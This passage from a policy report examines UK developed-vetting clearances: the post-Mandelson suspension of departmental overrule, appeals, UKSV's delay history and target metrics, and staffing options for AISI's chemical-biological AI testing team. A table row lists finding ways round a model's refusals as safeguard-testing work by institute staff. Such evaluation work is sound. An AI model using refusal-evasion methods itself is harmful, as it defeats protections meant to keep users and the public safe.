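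*Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026), published on GOV.UK on 1 June, describes a short review of the lessons from the Mandelson case. Fulford was to report to the Cabinet Secretary and the security minister, and the government promised to publish a summary "in due course", according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

The summary had still not appeared by 26 November. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026) records that in October the government had declined to respond to the select committee's recommendations on vetting because it was waiting for Fulford's "upcoming report". In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), the committee's chair called the report's absence "a real barrier to progress".

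There is no public sign that the government has lifted the suspension. It may have ended, though, because it was due to last only until Fulford completed his review, and he could do that some time before the findings are published. A department should assume that it still cannot overrule UKSV, and should ask the Cabinet Office before acting otherwise.

### Hiring a specialist whose risks look manageable

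Before April, a department could grant DV with restrictions despite a negative recommendation if it concluded that it could control the risk. It cannot do that while the suspension lasts. It can presumably still grant a restricted clearance if UKSV supports one, because it would not be overruling UKSV. The suspension should also not affect cases that UKSV decides itself.

The department therefore has to make its case before UKSV reaches a recommendation. Suppose the virologist's shares are the main concern. She could sell them before the interview and bring proof, or the sponsor could explain to UKSV that her post will not involve that company's models. Assessors consider what the post requires, so an accurate description of the role matters. It is unclear how much weight UKSV gives to a department's promise to supervise someone closely, so it is safer for the candidate to remove a risk before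 applying than for the department to offer to manage it.

If UKSV still advises against her, AISI can keep her on open research and give the secret part of the work to someone else. A team with only one virologist may then have to do without the expertise it created the post for.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, thinks departments should not be free to overrule security advice. It said in May that doing so "to suit some other objective is not acceptable", and that it had raised similar failures with the previous government. A department that badly wants to hire someone is poorly placed to judge whether that person is a risk, and a small institute with an urgent vacancy would also be tempted to overrule the advice.

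But UKSV does not bear the consequences of leaving a post empty, and the department knows far more about what the person will handle. Ministers still hold departments accountable for managing vetting risks. Jarvis repeated this on 8 June, weeks after the suspension took effect, in a second answer titled *Public Appointments* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Departments therefore remain responsible for these risks, although they can no longer accept one against UKSV's advice.

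The Mandelson case is a stronger argument for written reasons and a second senior signature than for a permanent ban. The select committee could not work out how officials had reached the decision or what they had done about the risk, and a proper record would have exposed a bad decision much earlier. It is not known how much a ban would change in practice. Jarvis gave no number when an MP asked how many people had received vetted government roles against UKSV's recommendation in the past five years.

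### Refusal and appeal

An organisation that refuses a clearance tells the candidate and, where possible, says why. National security or confidentiality may prevent it from giving reasons. The law does not require an employer to explain a refusal on security grounds to someone it is recruiting.

Every department that makes vetting decisions must have an internal appeal process, with one or two stages. Employees and contractors can use it, but applicants without a job offer cannot. AISI makes its appointments conditional on clearance, and it is unclear whether a conditional offer is enough to allow an appeal. The virologist should ask before she applies, because the answer determines whether she could challenge a mistake.

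If the internal appeal fails, she can go to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. She must notify the panel in writing within 28 days of receiving the internal result. The official *SVAP Tailored Review 2019* (2019) judged that the panel was working very effectively, but that review is now seven years old.

The suspension may weaken the internal appeal. If a department refuses DV on UKSV's advice and cannot overrule UKSV, its own appeal body may have little power to reverse the refusal. A candidate in that position would benefit from asking what the appeal can change before she spends months on it.

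### Keeping the clearance

The clearance belongs to the sponsoring authority, not the person vetted. The sponsor must tell UKSV when the holder leaves or no longer needs the clearance. Until then, the department or government-sponsored contractor is responsible for overseeing the holder. Holders can submit an Aftercare Incident Report through the same portal they used to apply.

The sponsor also starts the renewal when the clearance is due for review. Renewal involves the same mandatory checks as the first application, including the interview and the full financial review, although UKSV may leave out the referee interview. The virologist will have to explain her husband's business again, along with anything else that has changed since the last review. It would help her to keep her papers in order between reviews, and her sponsor should allow more time for the renewal if her finances or foreign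 connections have become more complicated.

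## How long developed vetting has taken

The most recent public figures for DV waiting times date from November 2022, when UKSV was coming out of its worst year. That month, 54% of the DV cases it completed had met its 95-day target. Ministers have since said that UKSV meets its targets but have published no figures to support this, so candidates applying today cannot look up the usual wait.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from two audits, published in 2018 and 2023, which cover all of UKSV's customers together. Neither has separate figures for AISI, which did not exist when the auditors did their work.

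### The merger that created UKSV

Until 2017, two organisations did most British vetting, one in the Ministry of Defence and one in the Foreign Office. In November 2015 the government announced that it would replace them with a single provider based on the defence model. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, said in the first of its two audits, *Investigation into national security vetting* (2018), that the government had not fully considered the benefits, costs and risks.

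The defence unit was an odd model to choose for DV, because it was completing fewer than two in ten DV cases on time while the Foreign Office unit was meeting its targets. The real gap may have been smaller, because the defence unit counted time from when an application arrived, even if it was incomplete, while the Foreign Office unit counted only from when the applicant had supplied everything correctly.

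The defence unit then installed new software in October 2016, three months before the merger. In the first week, 10 of the system's 13 essential functions did not work properly. Over the first four weeks, 93% of its automated checks against the police national computer failed, and staff had to redo them by hand. The unit completed 39% fewer cases a day that autumn than in the summer. UKSV took over the queue when it opened in January 2017.

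UKSV aimed to complete 85% of ordinary DV cases on time, which meant within 95 days for most of them. It completed nearly eight in ten on time in March 2017 but only two in ten in March 2018, and the rate had not improved by July. That month it had about 25,600 open cases of all kinds, including about 6,100 for DV. UKSV estimated that one DV case took 32 times as much effort as a CTC or SC case. On that estimate, DV accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the work in the queue, though it made up less than a quarter of the cases.

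UKSV could not resolve the delays quickly by recruiting. It wanted 595 staff but had never had more than 507. Hiring, vetting and training one replacement vetting officer took more than seven months and cost about £23,000.

The 2018 audit includes one estimate of the cost of delays, a Cabinet Office calculation that inefficiencies linked to the slow software cost UKSV's customers £17 million a year. This figure should be treated with some caution because it came from the Cabinet Office's own business case for reforming vetting, which nobody had yet formally approved, and the auditors had no other estimate to compare it with. It also covers all levels of clearance and doesn't separate out the cost of a late DV case.

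### The collapse of 2021 and 2022

UKSV recovered for a while. Its performance held up during the pandemic, when departments asked for fewer clearances, and it met the DV target as late as May 2021. Performance then fell to the lowest level UKSV had ever recorded. In April 2022 only 7% of the DV cases it completed met the 95-day target, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). By November the share had risen to 54%.

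The auditors also published how long new DV cases took, leaving out renewals. The table groups their figures into three bands.

| Year | Up to 95 days | 96 to 180 days | More than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 | 86.5% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| 2020-21 | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| 2021-22 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 12.3% |
| April to November 2022 | 34.0% | 36.6% | 29.5% |

The median developed vetting case took between 61 and 95 days in 2019-20, and between 121 and 150 days in 2022. The share of cases lasting more than 180 days rose much more, from about one in 29 to nearly one in three.

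These figures come from a crisis four years ago. They show how bad DV delays can get when the system is under strain, but they are not evidence of a backlog today.

### Why the waits grew

Demand for DV rose by 57% in 2021-22 as recruitment restarted after the pandemic. UKSV plans its staffing from forecasts that departments send the previous autumn, and demand exceeded those forecasts in 11 of the 12 months. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, told the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, that departments had underestimated how much recruitment the pandemic had held back, how far a worsening threat would increase demand for clearances, and how many people would change jobs (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Russia's invasion of Ukraine then brought more requests in 2022.

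UKSV was already short of staff in April 2021, when it had 669 and estimated that it needed 985. A Cabinet Office recruitment freeze made hiring harder, although UKSV was given a partial exemption that December. By November 2022 it had 877 staff, but its estimated need had risen to 1,145.

The software was also the same system that had failed badly in 2016. It was slow, and regular outages stopped work for long periods. The Cabinet Office had planned a £19 million replacement, the Future Vetting System, for February 2020. The project went £9 million over budget without the necessary approvals, and the Cabinet Office wrote off £2.5 million. In June 2021 it moved what remained of the project into a broader reform, the Vetting Transformation programme.

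That programme ended too. *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme* (Dunton, 2024) reports that the Cabinet Office closed it because UKSV's customers could not afford it and preferred smaller improvements. Cat Little, the department's top official, told MPs that work on software and cybersecurity would continue in stages. It is unclear how much of the old system UKSV still uses.

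The surge in demand that officials emphasised at the hearing explains why 2022 was so bad, but not why UKSV had met its DV target in only 20 of the 68 months since April 2017. UKSV had been short of staff and had relied on poor software since its first year, so it had very little spare capacity when demand rose.

### How renewals paid for the recovery

UKSV shortened the wait for new applicants partly by delaying reviews of existing DV holders. From July 2022 it extended most clearances due for renewal by 12 months, with exceptions for high-risk cases, and focused on new applications.

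| | April 2022 | November 2022 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for a new DV case | 177 days | 98 days | 95 days |
| Average for a DV renewal | 190 days | 255 days | 200 days |

The renewal target was 95 days until April 2022, when UKSV raised it to 200. The total number of DV cases in hand fell from 14,600 in June to 11,700 in November, but 1,200 of that reduction came from extending renewals, which would still have to be processed later.

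The government had already postponed renewals in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Many of them came due together in 2021-22, just as demand for new clearances jumped. The earlier postponements therefore helped to cause the crisis that the government was now trying to solve by postponing renewals again.

Late reviews also created a security risk, because DV holders kept their access to TOP SECRET material while nobody rechecked their debts, relationships or foreign contacts. DV holders and their managers must complete annual appraisal forms, which are meant to catch changes between reviews, but UKSV recorded only 49% of the forms it should have received over two years. It had also missed its target for scheduled aftercare checks every month since April 2018.

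Devine defended the policy, saying customers agreed that it was better to extend the clearance of someone who had held it for seven years without trouble than to make a new recruit wait nine months to start a critical job. Patricia Dreghorn, then UKSV's chief executive, added that her staff ran automated checks on renewals and opened a full review if anything worrying came up. That is a reasonable answer for a single year, but Devine accepted that postponing renewals year after year had created further problems.

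### What the 95-day target measures

UKSV's headline measure is the share of completed cases that met the target. It is easy to understand and works fairly well when the queue is stable, but it can be very misleading while an organisation is clearing old cases.

UKSV's score falls when it completes more of its oldest cases. Suppose it completes 100 DV cases in a month. If 60 of them have been open for seven months and 40 are recent, it scores 40%. If it leaves the 60 old cases and completes 100 recent ones instead, it scores 100%, although 60 people are still waiting after eight months.

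The 7% for April 2022 was therefore the share of cases UKSV finished that month that had met the 95-day target. Many of the people in the other 93% had applied the previous year, so the figure was not the chance that someone applying in April would get a decision within 95 days. Someone who applied in August 2022 probably had a much better chance than 7%.

The score can also overstate performance, because a vetting service can raise it by leaving difficult cases until later. During the 2017 recovery, the Ministry of Defence allowed UKSV to stop taking CTC and SC cases in order of age. The National Audit Office noted that this meant UKSV could put complex cases lower in the queue. The share of those checks completed on time rose from 54% in October 2017 to 79% in November. The score alone could not show whether this improvement was genuine, but most of it probably was, since UKSV had also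 added staff and simplified the process, and the number of open CTC and SC cases fell by 41% between August and December.

The target also doesn't distinguish a case that takes 96 days from one that takes 400, so UKSV could meet it every month even if 15% of its cases took more than a year. The slow cases matter more than the typical one for the specialists AISI wants to hire, many of whom have lived abroad.

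The score counts a case only when UKSV completes it, so a candidate who gives up after eight months presumably never counts. The Stack's *UK security vetting delays mount* quoted a contractor who had already waited more than ten months for a clearance of unspecified level. That is one person's account, but the score would omit any such wait until UKSV completed the case.

### Net days and real days

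The 95 days are "net" days, which exclude time UKSV spends waiting for something outside its control. If a candidate takes three weeks to find her bank statements, or another agency takes two months to reply, that time can be left out. UKSV also records "gross" times, which include periods when a case is with a third party, but the auditors published only net figures. Candidates therefore waited longer than the tables above show.

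The count probably also leaves out the employer's BPSS checks at the start and, when a department makes the final decision, the time that takes. Devine told the committee in early 2023 that UKSV made the decision in 70% of clearances, so departments made it in about 30%.

A sponsor who tells a new recruit to expect DV in "95 days" is mistaken, because the target allows 15% of cases to take longer and does not measure the time from the job offer to the first day of secret work.

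UKSV relaxed two of its targets in April 2022. It raised the renewal target to 200 days and lowered the share of priority DV cases it aimed to complete within 30 days from 95% to 90%. Each customer can mark up to 3% of its requests as priority. UKSV then met the new priority target every month up to the audit. A later statement that UKSV "meets its targets" is hard to interpret without knowing the targets.

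The auditors saw the weakness in these measures and recommended that the Cabinet Office adopt new ones that reflect what customers need and avoid "perverse incentives". UKSV was already reviewing its indicators and collecting data on how many cases it held and how long each took. Dreghorn told the committee that each member of staff had an individual target, and a weekly target gives staff good reason to pick up easy cases first. Neither audit reports that staff did this, and customers generally complained about the speed of UKSV's decisions, not their quality.

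### The parliamentary inquiry of 2023

At the hearing on 6 February 2023, Alex Chisholm, then the Cabinet Office's top official, said UKSV expected to clear the backlog by around the summer. Dreghorn gave October as the date for clearing the backlog of DV renewals. She projected that UKSV would complete new DV cases within 60 days, because the queue for them was already short enough.

The MP Jill Mortimer suggested that UKSV had improved one set of waiting times only by moving staff from another. She was partly right, as the renewal figures show. But Chisholm said UKSV had completed more than 2,000 DV cases in December 2022, compared with about 800 a year earlier, with about 20% more staff. If those figures are right, UKSV was doing far more work as well as changing which cases it did first.

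The committee published its report on 12 May, and the government replied on 21 July, according to UK Parliament's *Performance of the UK Security Vetting service* (2023). The MPs concluded that the Cabinet Office had failed to get a grip on vetting since taking responsibility for it in 2020, according to techUK's *Committee of Public Accounts publish report*. Dunton's *MPs doubt Cabinet Office’s ability to fix security-vetting failings* (2023) reports that they also accused the department of "blocking" reform and ignoring risks.

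MPs and officials disagreed about whether the delays were driving good people away. Auditors had found that DV cancellations between April and November 2022 were 19% higher than a year before, and UKSV had told them the most likely reason was that the person had found another job. Devine saw no evidence that vetting was losing good candidates, because cancellations had risen only in line with the number of cases. He also found that 146 of the 216 cancellations in October were renewals, and thought many of those people had probably retired or moved to work that did not need DV. The committee disagreed, and its report found that delays were putting off the best candidates, according to Hencke (2023).

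Devine's figures weaken the argument from cancellations, but they are not conclusive, because UKSV's data exclude scientists who hear about the wait and never apply. Devine also acknowledged that the government did not know how many people took other jobs because of vetting delays.

### The effect on departments' work

Nobody has published a proper measure of how the delays affected government work. The 2023 audit records complaints from customers and ministers and warns that slow clearances could hold up national security work. But it expressly did not assess the effect on departments' operations, and it does not count delayed projects or estimate their cost.

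In May 2022 a minister told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had not assessed the effect on other departments. When the MP Peter Grant asked why, Chisholm said that the Cabinet Office did not have a complete assessment and that the audit had helped to provide a useful overall picture. That was a weak answer, because the auditors had specifically excluded the effect on other departments.

In December 2025, an MP again asked for an assessment of how vetting delays affected recruitment and projects. The answer, published by Parallel Parliament, stated that UKSV had met its targets since April 2024 and that it worked with departments to forecast demand, but included no assessment. Any claim that DV delays have held back AI testing is therefore an inference from how vetting works, and cannot be confirmed from either audit.

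### What ministers have said since

The first sign of a lasting recovery came in March 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2024), John Glen, then a Cabinet Office minister, said that UKSV was again processing CTC checks, SC checks and new DV cases within the agreed times. UKSV was still catching up on DV renewals, five months after the October date that Dreghorn had given MPs.

UKSV completed the last stage of its recovery programme on 1 April 2024, according to Dan Jarvis's answer of November 2025, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. He said UKSV was meeting all its targets and that customers now regarded it as a stable service. Dunton reports that Little had told MPs much the same a year earlier.

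MPs have repeatedly asked for the numbers behind these statements. In November 2025, one asked what share of DV cases UKSV had completed within 95 days in each of the past six months. Jarvis replied that UKSV met its targets but gave no figure (Parallel Parliament). A question about average times at each level, including DV renewals, got a similar reply (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025).

In April 2026 an MP asked about the longest wait in the past two years, which the target leaves out. In Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), Jarvis repeated that UKSV was meeting its targets and said the government does not disclose "granular performance data". On the same day he declined to say how many people had passed or failed DV in 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026).

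The government has remained silent since then. UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026) records a question about how many people without the necessary clearance had received "Fit and Proper Person" exemptions in 2025. The number might have shown how often the Foreign Office let people work without clearance. The department replied on 8 September that the government does not comment on security matters.

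### How far to trust the claim that UKSV meets its targets

The claim is plausible because the average for new DV cases was down to 98 days in November 2022 and falling every month, and ministers from two governments have since described the same recovery. A false statement to Parliament would also be a serious matter, and the departments that use UKSV would know it was wrong.

It is less clear what the claim means. Jarvis's answer of November 2025 refers to the targets "as set out in the PAC report", the Public Accounts Committee's report of 2023. This suggests that UKSV still aims to complete 85% of new DV cases within 95 days. But in another answer that month he said that UKSV and its customers regularly review the targets, and he did not state the current ones. Even if the target is unchanged, UKSV could meet it while some cases take much longer. In 2019-20, 86.5% of new DV cases took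 no more than 95 days, but 3.5% took more than 180.

The government says it keeps detailed figures secret because they could prejudice national security and give insight into the thresholds it uses. That is a fair reason not to publish how many people fail DV, since a hostile state could learn something about how strict the checks are, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold waiting times. The auditors published years of monthly data on DV, including requests and completions, which revealed far more about the size of the cleared workforce than an average wait would.

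The vetting agency in Australia, another member of the Five Eyes, publishes how long clearances take at different levels, alongside the target for each. In figures updated on 26 November, AGSVA (2026) reported that a Baseline clearance, the lowest level, took 21 days over the past year against a target of 20. The next level, Negative Vetting 1, took 70 days, up from 53 in 2025-26, against a target of 70. Australian employers can see from these figures that waits have grown, but British employers have no public way to check this for UK clearances.

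AISI's managers may be able to learn more than the public can. Glen said in his March 2024 answer that departments receive regular updates on UKSV's performance through governance boards and from its customer management team. AISI could ask its parent department for the latest update, particularly the gross time new DV cases take and how long the slowest tenth have been waiting.

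## Staffing a testing team around the wait

AISI does not publish how many of its staff hold DV, how many are waiting for it or how many DV posts are empty. No known parliamentary answer, committee evidence or public staff account describes a hire that AISI lost or delayed because of vetting. The claim that vetting slows AISI down is therefore a reasonable inference from the record of delays across government and from AISI's job adverts, some of which require DV. Nobody outside government can say how large the effect is.

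### What is known about AISI's staffing

AISI grew quickly from a small base. It took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, according to its *Third progress report*, and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, but may have counted only technical staff, since AISI's website claimed over 100 of them. Neither source gives a number for the Chem-Bio team, where DV matters most.

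There is little evidence about vacancies either. In late November AISI's careers page listed no open technical roles, perhaps because the teams are full or AISI is between recruitment rounds. More posts are probably coming. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 24 October the government promised AISI an extra £120 million. The government also promised £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab will probably want some of the same specialists as the Chem-Bio team, and any who need DV will join the same queue.

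The best evidence that AISI worries about slow hiring is *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted normally expect to go from application to their first day in about a week. The Commission let AISI hire some of them without the usual open competition, and later extended the arrangement. Its account does not mention vetting, which an exemption from open competition presumably does not shorten. The DV target alone is 95 days, which gives a specialist who expects to start within a week a good reason to look at other offers.

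Before AISI existed, ministers elsewhere in government complained about similar problems. According to the National Audit Office, 33 of the 62 ministerial letters about vetting between October 2020 and October 2022 concerned late clearances or their effect on jobs and national security recruitment.

There is also some evidence that AISI copes well with vetting delays. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which would be hard if vetting had badly disrupted its work. However, its published findings presumably come mostly from work that needs no TOP SECRET material, so they are weak evidence about its secret work.

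### Does GCHQ's shortfall help?

In an article about vetting delays in January 2023, The Stack noted that GCHQ, which requires DV, had recruited 397 people in its last reported year, 46% of its target of 859. These figures alone don't show that vetting delays caused the shortfall.

The figures do not show that slow vetting caused GCHQ to miss its target. GCHQ could also have missed it because private companies pay more, because too few people applied or because the target was too ambitious. The Stack does not give the year of the figures. UKSV finished more than nine in ten new DV cases within 95 days in 2020-21, but fewer than half in 2021-22, so slow vetting is an unlikely explanation if GCHQ's figures are for the earlier year. GCHQ's recruits also may not have gone through UKSV, which is the main provider of clearances but not the only one.

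GCHQ's experience shows that even a famous employer with a large recruitment operation can struggle to fill posts that require developed vetting. To show that vetting was the cause, GCHQ would have to publish how many people accepted an offer and then withdrew during vetting.

### How many people are waiting at any one time

A manager can use Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, to estimate how many of her team will be waiting for clearance. The average number waiting equals the number who join each year multiplied by the average wait in years.

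Suppose a team of 20 replaces 5 people a year and every replacement needs DV. On average, the team has 5 × 95/365, or about 1.3, people waiting if DV takes 95 days, and about 2.5 if it takes 180 days. The table also shows a larger programme with 25 joiners a year, which is plausible for an institute that once took on 23 researchers in about four months.

| Assumptions | Waiting at 95 days | Waiting at 180 days |
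|---|---|---|
| 5 joiners a year, all cleared | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 posts filled a year, 1 in 5 candidates withdraws or fails | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 25 joiners a year, all cleared | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| 25 posts filled a year, 1 in 5 candidates withdraws or fails | 8.1 | 15.4 |

All of these inputs are assumptions, and none comes from AISI. The drop-out rate is especially uncertain because the government will not say how many DV applicants withdraw or fail. The nearest evidence is what officials told MPs about DV cancellations, which numbered 216 in October 2022 and 202 in November, according to UK Parliament. UKSV had averaged about 1,500 DV requests a month since 2018, so roughly one case in seven ended in cancellation. Nearly two-thirds of those were renewals, so the assumed drop-out rate of one in five is probably too high for withdrawals alone, but it leaves some room for refusals.

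Average vetting times understate how much a failed application harms a small team. If the only candidate for a post fails after 95 days and vetting a second candidate takes just as long, the post is without a cleared person for 190 days, plus the time it takes to find the second candidate.

The averages also don't show when waits overlap. If all five joiners apply in September, five people will be waiting until December and none for the rest of the year. The average is still 1.3, but a quarter of the team will lack DV if a developer offers a model in October.

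The rule uses the average wait, which one slow case can raise a lot. Suppose four recruits take 80 days each and the fifth, who has lived in three countries, takes 300. The average wait is then 124 days, which means 1.7 people in the queue, and the fifth recruit accounts for almost half of the waiting. This is a good reason to find out early which candidate has a complicated history and give that person the most help with paperwork.

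### The wait against the pace of new models

The leading AI model may change more than once during a single DV application. If we assume that each model keeps its lead for seven weeks, the lead would change about twice during a 95-day wait and three or four times during a 180-day wait.

A recruit may miss more or fewer than two tests, because AISI may see a model that never takes the lead, or may not see one that does. But on the same assumption, anyone AISI hires because of a particular model will get DV only after that model has lost its lead. It makes more sense to hire for skills that will apply to the next several models, and to assume that the existing team will test the current one.

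### What people can do while they wait

People waiting for DV can still do useful work on most of what the Chem-Bio team does, which is the obvious objection to the table above. The first column below lists duties from AISI's *Expression of Interest*, its open call for Chem-Bio staff. The other two columns are a judgement about where DV is likely to matter, since AISI does not publish this.

| Duty | Possible without DV | May have to wait for DV |
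|---|---|---|
| Designing and running evaluations | Writing questions from published science and running open tests | Using TOP SECRET codeword reports to choose the questions |
| Building tools and automated methods | Nearly everything, with dummy data | Repairs on a machine that holds TOP SECRET tests |
| Investigating safeguards | Finding ways round a model's refusals | Judging whether the answers match a secret concern |
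| Threat modelling | Mapping routes to harm from open literature | Comparing them with intelligence on real attackers |
| Advising companies and officials | Reporting open results | Discussing TOP SECRET findings |

If a third of the job needs DV, a team with 1.3 people waiting loses the work of about 0.4 of a person. With a 180-day wait, the larger programme has 12 people waiting but loses the work of about 4. On these numbers, the wait is a minor problem for most teams but a serious one for a few.

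However, the objection holds only if the recruit has already started. Under the SC-first rule in AISI's earlier adverts, a recruit could start once SC came through. UKSV aims to finish 85% of those checks within 25 days, though in 2022, 72% took longer. Under the November call, appointment depends on DV, so a recruit who is waiting may not be working for AISI at all. In that case the team loses all of that person's work, and the full figures in the first table apply. The choice between these two rules probably matters more to AISI than moderate changes in UKSV's speed.

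Even when recruits start early, the lost third can be the part that the team most needs. A virologist who has spent three months writing excellent open questions still cannot replace a cleared expert when somebody has to judge a model's answers against secret intelligence. Her work can also add to the load on cleared colleagues. If ten uncleared scientists write questions and two DV holders must check them all against secret material, hiring an eleventh writer mostly adds to the backlog. The manager should then give new recruits work that doesn't pass through the DV holders, such as building tools or testing safeguards.

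### Hiring people who already hold DV

A candidate with a current DV may be able to start secret work much sooner. A registered sponsor can check a candidate's clearance with the Vetting Status Indicator, a search tool on UKSV's portal that *United Kingdom Security Vetting* describes in its guidance for sponsors. It is worth checking before interviews, because candidates can be wrong about whether their clearance is still live.

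An existing DV may still not transfer smoothly. Patricia Dreghorn, then UKSV's chief executive, told MPs in 2023 that departments can have different security requirements, for example when they post someone overseas. UKSV wanted to make clearances easier to move by making more of the decisions itself, but the reform programme that included this has since closed. Before promising a start date, AISI should therefore ask whether its parent department will accept the candidate's clearance as it stands and whether the clearance carries any restrictions.

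The main problem is how few people already hold DV clearance. The National Audit Office estimated that DV holders should have completed 105,500 annual security forms over the two years to December 2022, which implies about 53,000 holders. Many of them work in defence, and very few are likely to know much about both virology and frontier AI. A manager who will only hire people who already have clearance will often have to accept a weaker scientist.

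Hiring only people who already hold DV seems sensible for some posts. An engineer who administers classified machines needs skills that are fairly common in defence and intelligence, so AISI can reasonably look for one with DV. For a scientist who judges whether a model could help someone make a weapon, expertise matters more than existing clearance, and waiting a few months is usually better than hiring the wrong person. Either approach can make sense for leadership posts. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, previously led on AI at GCHQ and also ran an AI research lab, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*, but few people have both kinds of experience.

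Hiring a DV holder from another department often just moves the wait to that department. If AISI recruits a cleared chemist from the Ministry of Defence, the ministry may have to put her replacement through DV.

### Borrowing staff

Borrowing someone from another public body can be quicker than hiring permanently, and the lender gets its employee back. The defence laboratory Dstl is an obvious place for AISI to ask, because the two have a partnership, as the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) notes. Dstl is likely to have cleared scientists who understand chemical and biological weapons, though there is no public record of how many it lends to AISI, if any.

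UKSV did the same when it was short of people. Dreghorn told MPs that it had borrowed staff from the tax authority and looked to military police who were unfit for active duty, mainly because they were already vetted, which made the process "much easier, quicker and slicker".

AISI does not control when borrowed staff leave. If a new threat emerges, Dstl will want its chemist back just when AISI also needs her. Borrowing is therefore better for covering a gap of known length, such as the months until a recruit's DV comes through, than for filling a permanent role. AISI should also settle in writing who remains the sponsor during the loan, since the sponsor is responsible for overseeing the clearance. AISI could also use American specialists, but only if Britain recognises their US clearances.

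The strongest specialists in many subjects work at universities and companies, but most of them presumably have no clearance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the American government should prepare a reserve of outside experts for AI emergencies. Keeping hundreds of experts on the payroll would cost too much, and the most current knowledge is usually outside government. The argument applies to Britain too, but the reserve would be little use for secret work unless its members had DV before the emergency.

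British vetting does not suit short assignments well. At the 2023 hearing, the MP Jonathan Djanogly asked how many people needed clearance only for a brief project. Devine, the government's chief security officer, replied that UKSV often doesn't have that information when a case opens. An outside toxicologist whom AISI wants for three months may therefore join the same queue as someone who will stay for ten years. If her vetting took 95 days, she would get her clearance just after the project ended.

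### Using the priority route

When the National Audit Office examined UKSV in 2022, each customer could mark 3% of its requests as priority, and UKSV aimed to finish most priority DV cases within 30 days. It was meeting that target by then, but only after lowering it. It had met its target in only 23 of the previous 60 months.

A sponsor should check that this route still exists. UKSV's public guidance for sponsors, last updated in November 2024, does not mention it, and UKSV's planned move to a new agency could change the rules again.

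Under the 3% limit, AISI's 25 requests a year would not entitle it to even one priority case. It would have to compete with the rest of its parent department for a share of the department's allowance. One priority case among 25 joiners would reduce the average number waiting only from 6.5 to 6.3, but two among five joiners would reduce it from 1.3 to 0.9.

A priority request is therefore best used to protect a team against a damaging gap, for example when one of its two DV holders resigns. It makes less sense for a recruit who has months of open work to do. It also helps to choose someone whose papers are ready, because the 30 days, like the 95, are net days. They exclude time spent waiting for outside replies, such as from a foreign bank, and priority does not shorten that wait.

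The government can also go beyond the 3%. In 2022 UKSV separately fast-tracked clearances for work on the war in Ukraine, which raised the priority share to 4.9% of DV cases. It also gave priority to airport workers' CTC checks. The share for CTC and SC together reached 13%, which Dreghorn told MPs was not sustainable because UKSV did not want to keep putting some applicants ahead of others. AISI could ask for similar treatment if AI suddenly became a more urgent threat, but relying on this for ordinary recruitment would be unwise because every case that moves up the queue delays someone else.

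### Starting before a vacancy opens

Most vacancies are predictable in number, even if nobody knows who will leave. The team of 20 that loses 5 people a year should expect to lose 1.3 during any 95-day wait and 2.5 during any 180-day wait. To have a replacement ready when somebody leaves, the team should therefore always have about as many people in vetting as the earlier calculation gives, which is one or two if DV is quick and two or three if it is slow.

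AISI already collects names in advance through its open call, and its recruiters contact people if a suitable post comes up. This shortens the search but probably can't shorten the vetting, because a sponsor has to confirm that a role requires the clearance before UKSV opens a case. AISI therefore cannot put everyone on the list through DV in case it needs them. That would also be unfair to people who might answer three hours of questions about their private lives and never get a job.

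AISI can instead hire slightly ahead of need. Appointing a scientist on £90,000 95 days before an expected vacancy would cost roughly £27,000 before payroll taxes, including the pension contribution AISI states for the grade it advertises at that salary. The scientist can do open work meanwhile, so the real cost is lower. This looks like good value for a team that would otherwise have only one DV holder, but it would be harder to justify for a post that three colleagues could cover.

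A cheaper way to provide cover is to put an existing SC holder through DV, if that person has a real need for the access. A colleague who already supports the secret work and knows the team's methods is a good candidate. If she passes, the team can replace a departing DV holder immediately and recruit for her old post, which may need only SC.

Early starts also help UKSV if it knows about them. Departments send it their forecasts each October for the financial year starting the following April. The government announced AISI's extra £120 million on 24 October, so the forecast for 2027-28 may well have gone in before anyone had worked out how many new DV posts the money would fund. AISI's managers should ask their parent department now whether the forecast includes those posts, and send UKSV a correction if it does not.

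## Clearances on the American side

CAISI fills some posts only with people who already hold a clearance, whereas AISI puts new recruits through DV. CAISI avoids the vetting wait for those posts, but it depends on other agencies to have cleared the people it recruits or borrows.

### What CAISI asks for

In an advert for an expert on offensive hacking, CAISI states that the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence", so applicants must hold a current TS/SCI clearance. TS means Top Secret, and SCI is sensitive compartmented information, which is mostly intelligence and is the American counterpart of British codeword material. CAISI's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, an advert that a job board republished in May 2026, sets the same condition and also requires US citizenship.

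CAISI does not mention a clearance in its advert for a specialist to test biological AI models, even though the tests relate to national security. AISI requires both SC and DV for its closest equivalent role. The duties are similar, which suggests that much of this work can go ahead without secret material, although CAISI may add conditions later in the hiring process.

NIST has also advertised a post that requires the holder to be "able to obtain and maintain" a TS/SCI clearance, though it is unclear whether the post was at CAISI. A candidate could apply without a clearance and wait for one after the offer, as AISI's recruits do.

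NIST hires for CAISI's technical posts under a special authority for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates". Asking for a current clearance reduces the number of candidates further. But clearance does not fully explain the shortage, since NIST used the same authority for the biological models post.

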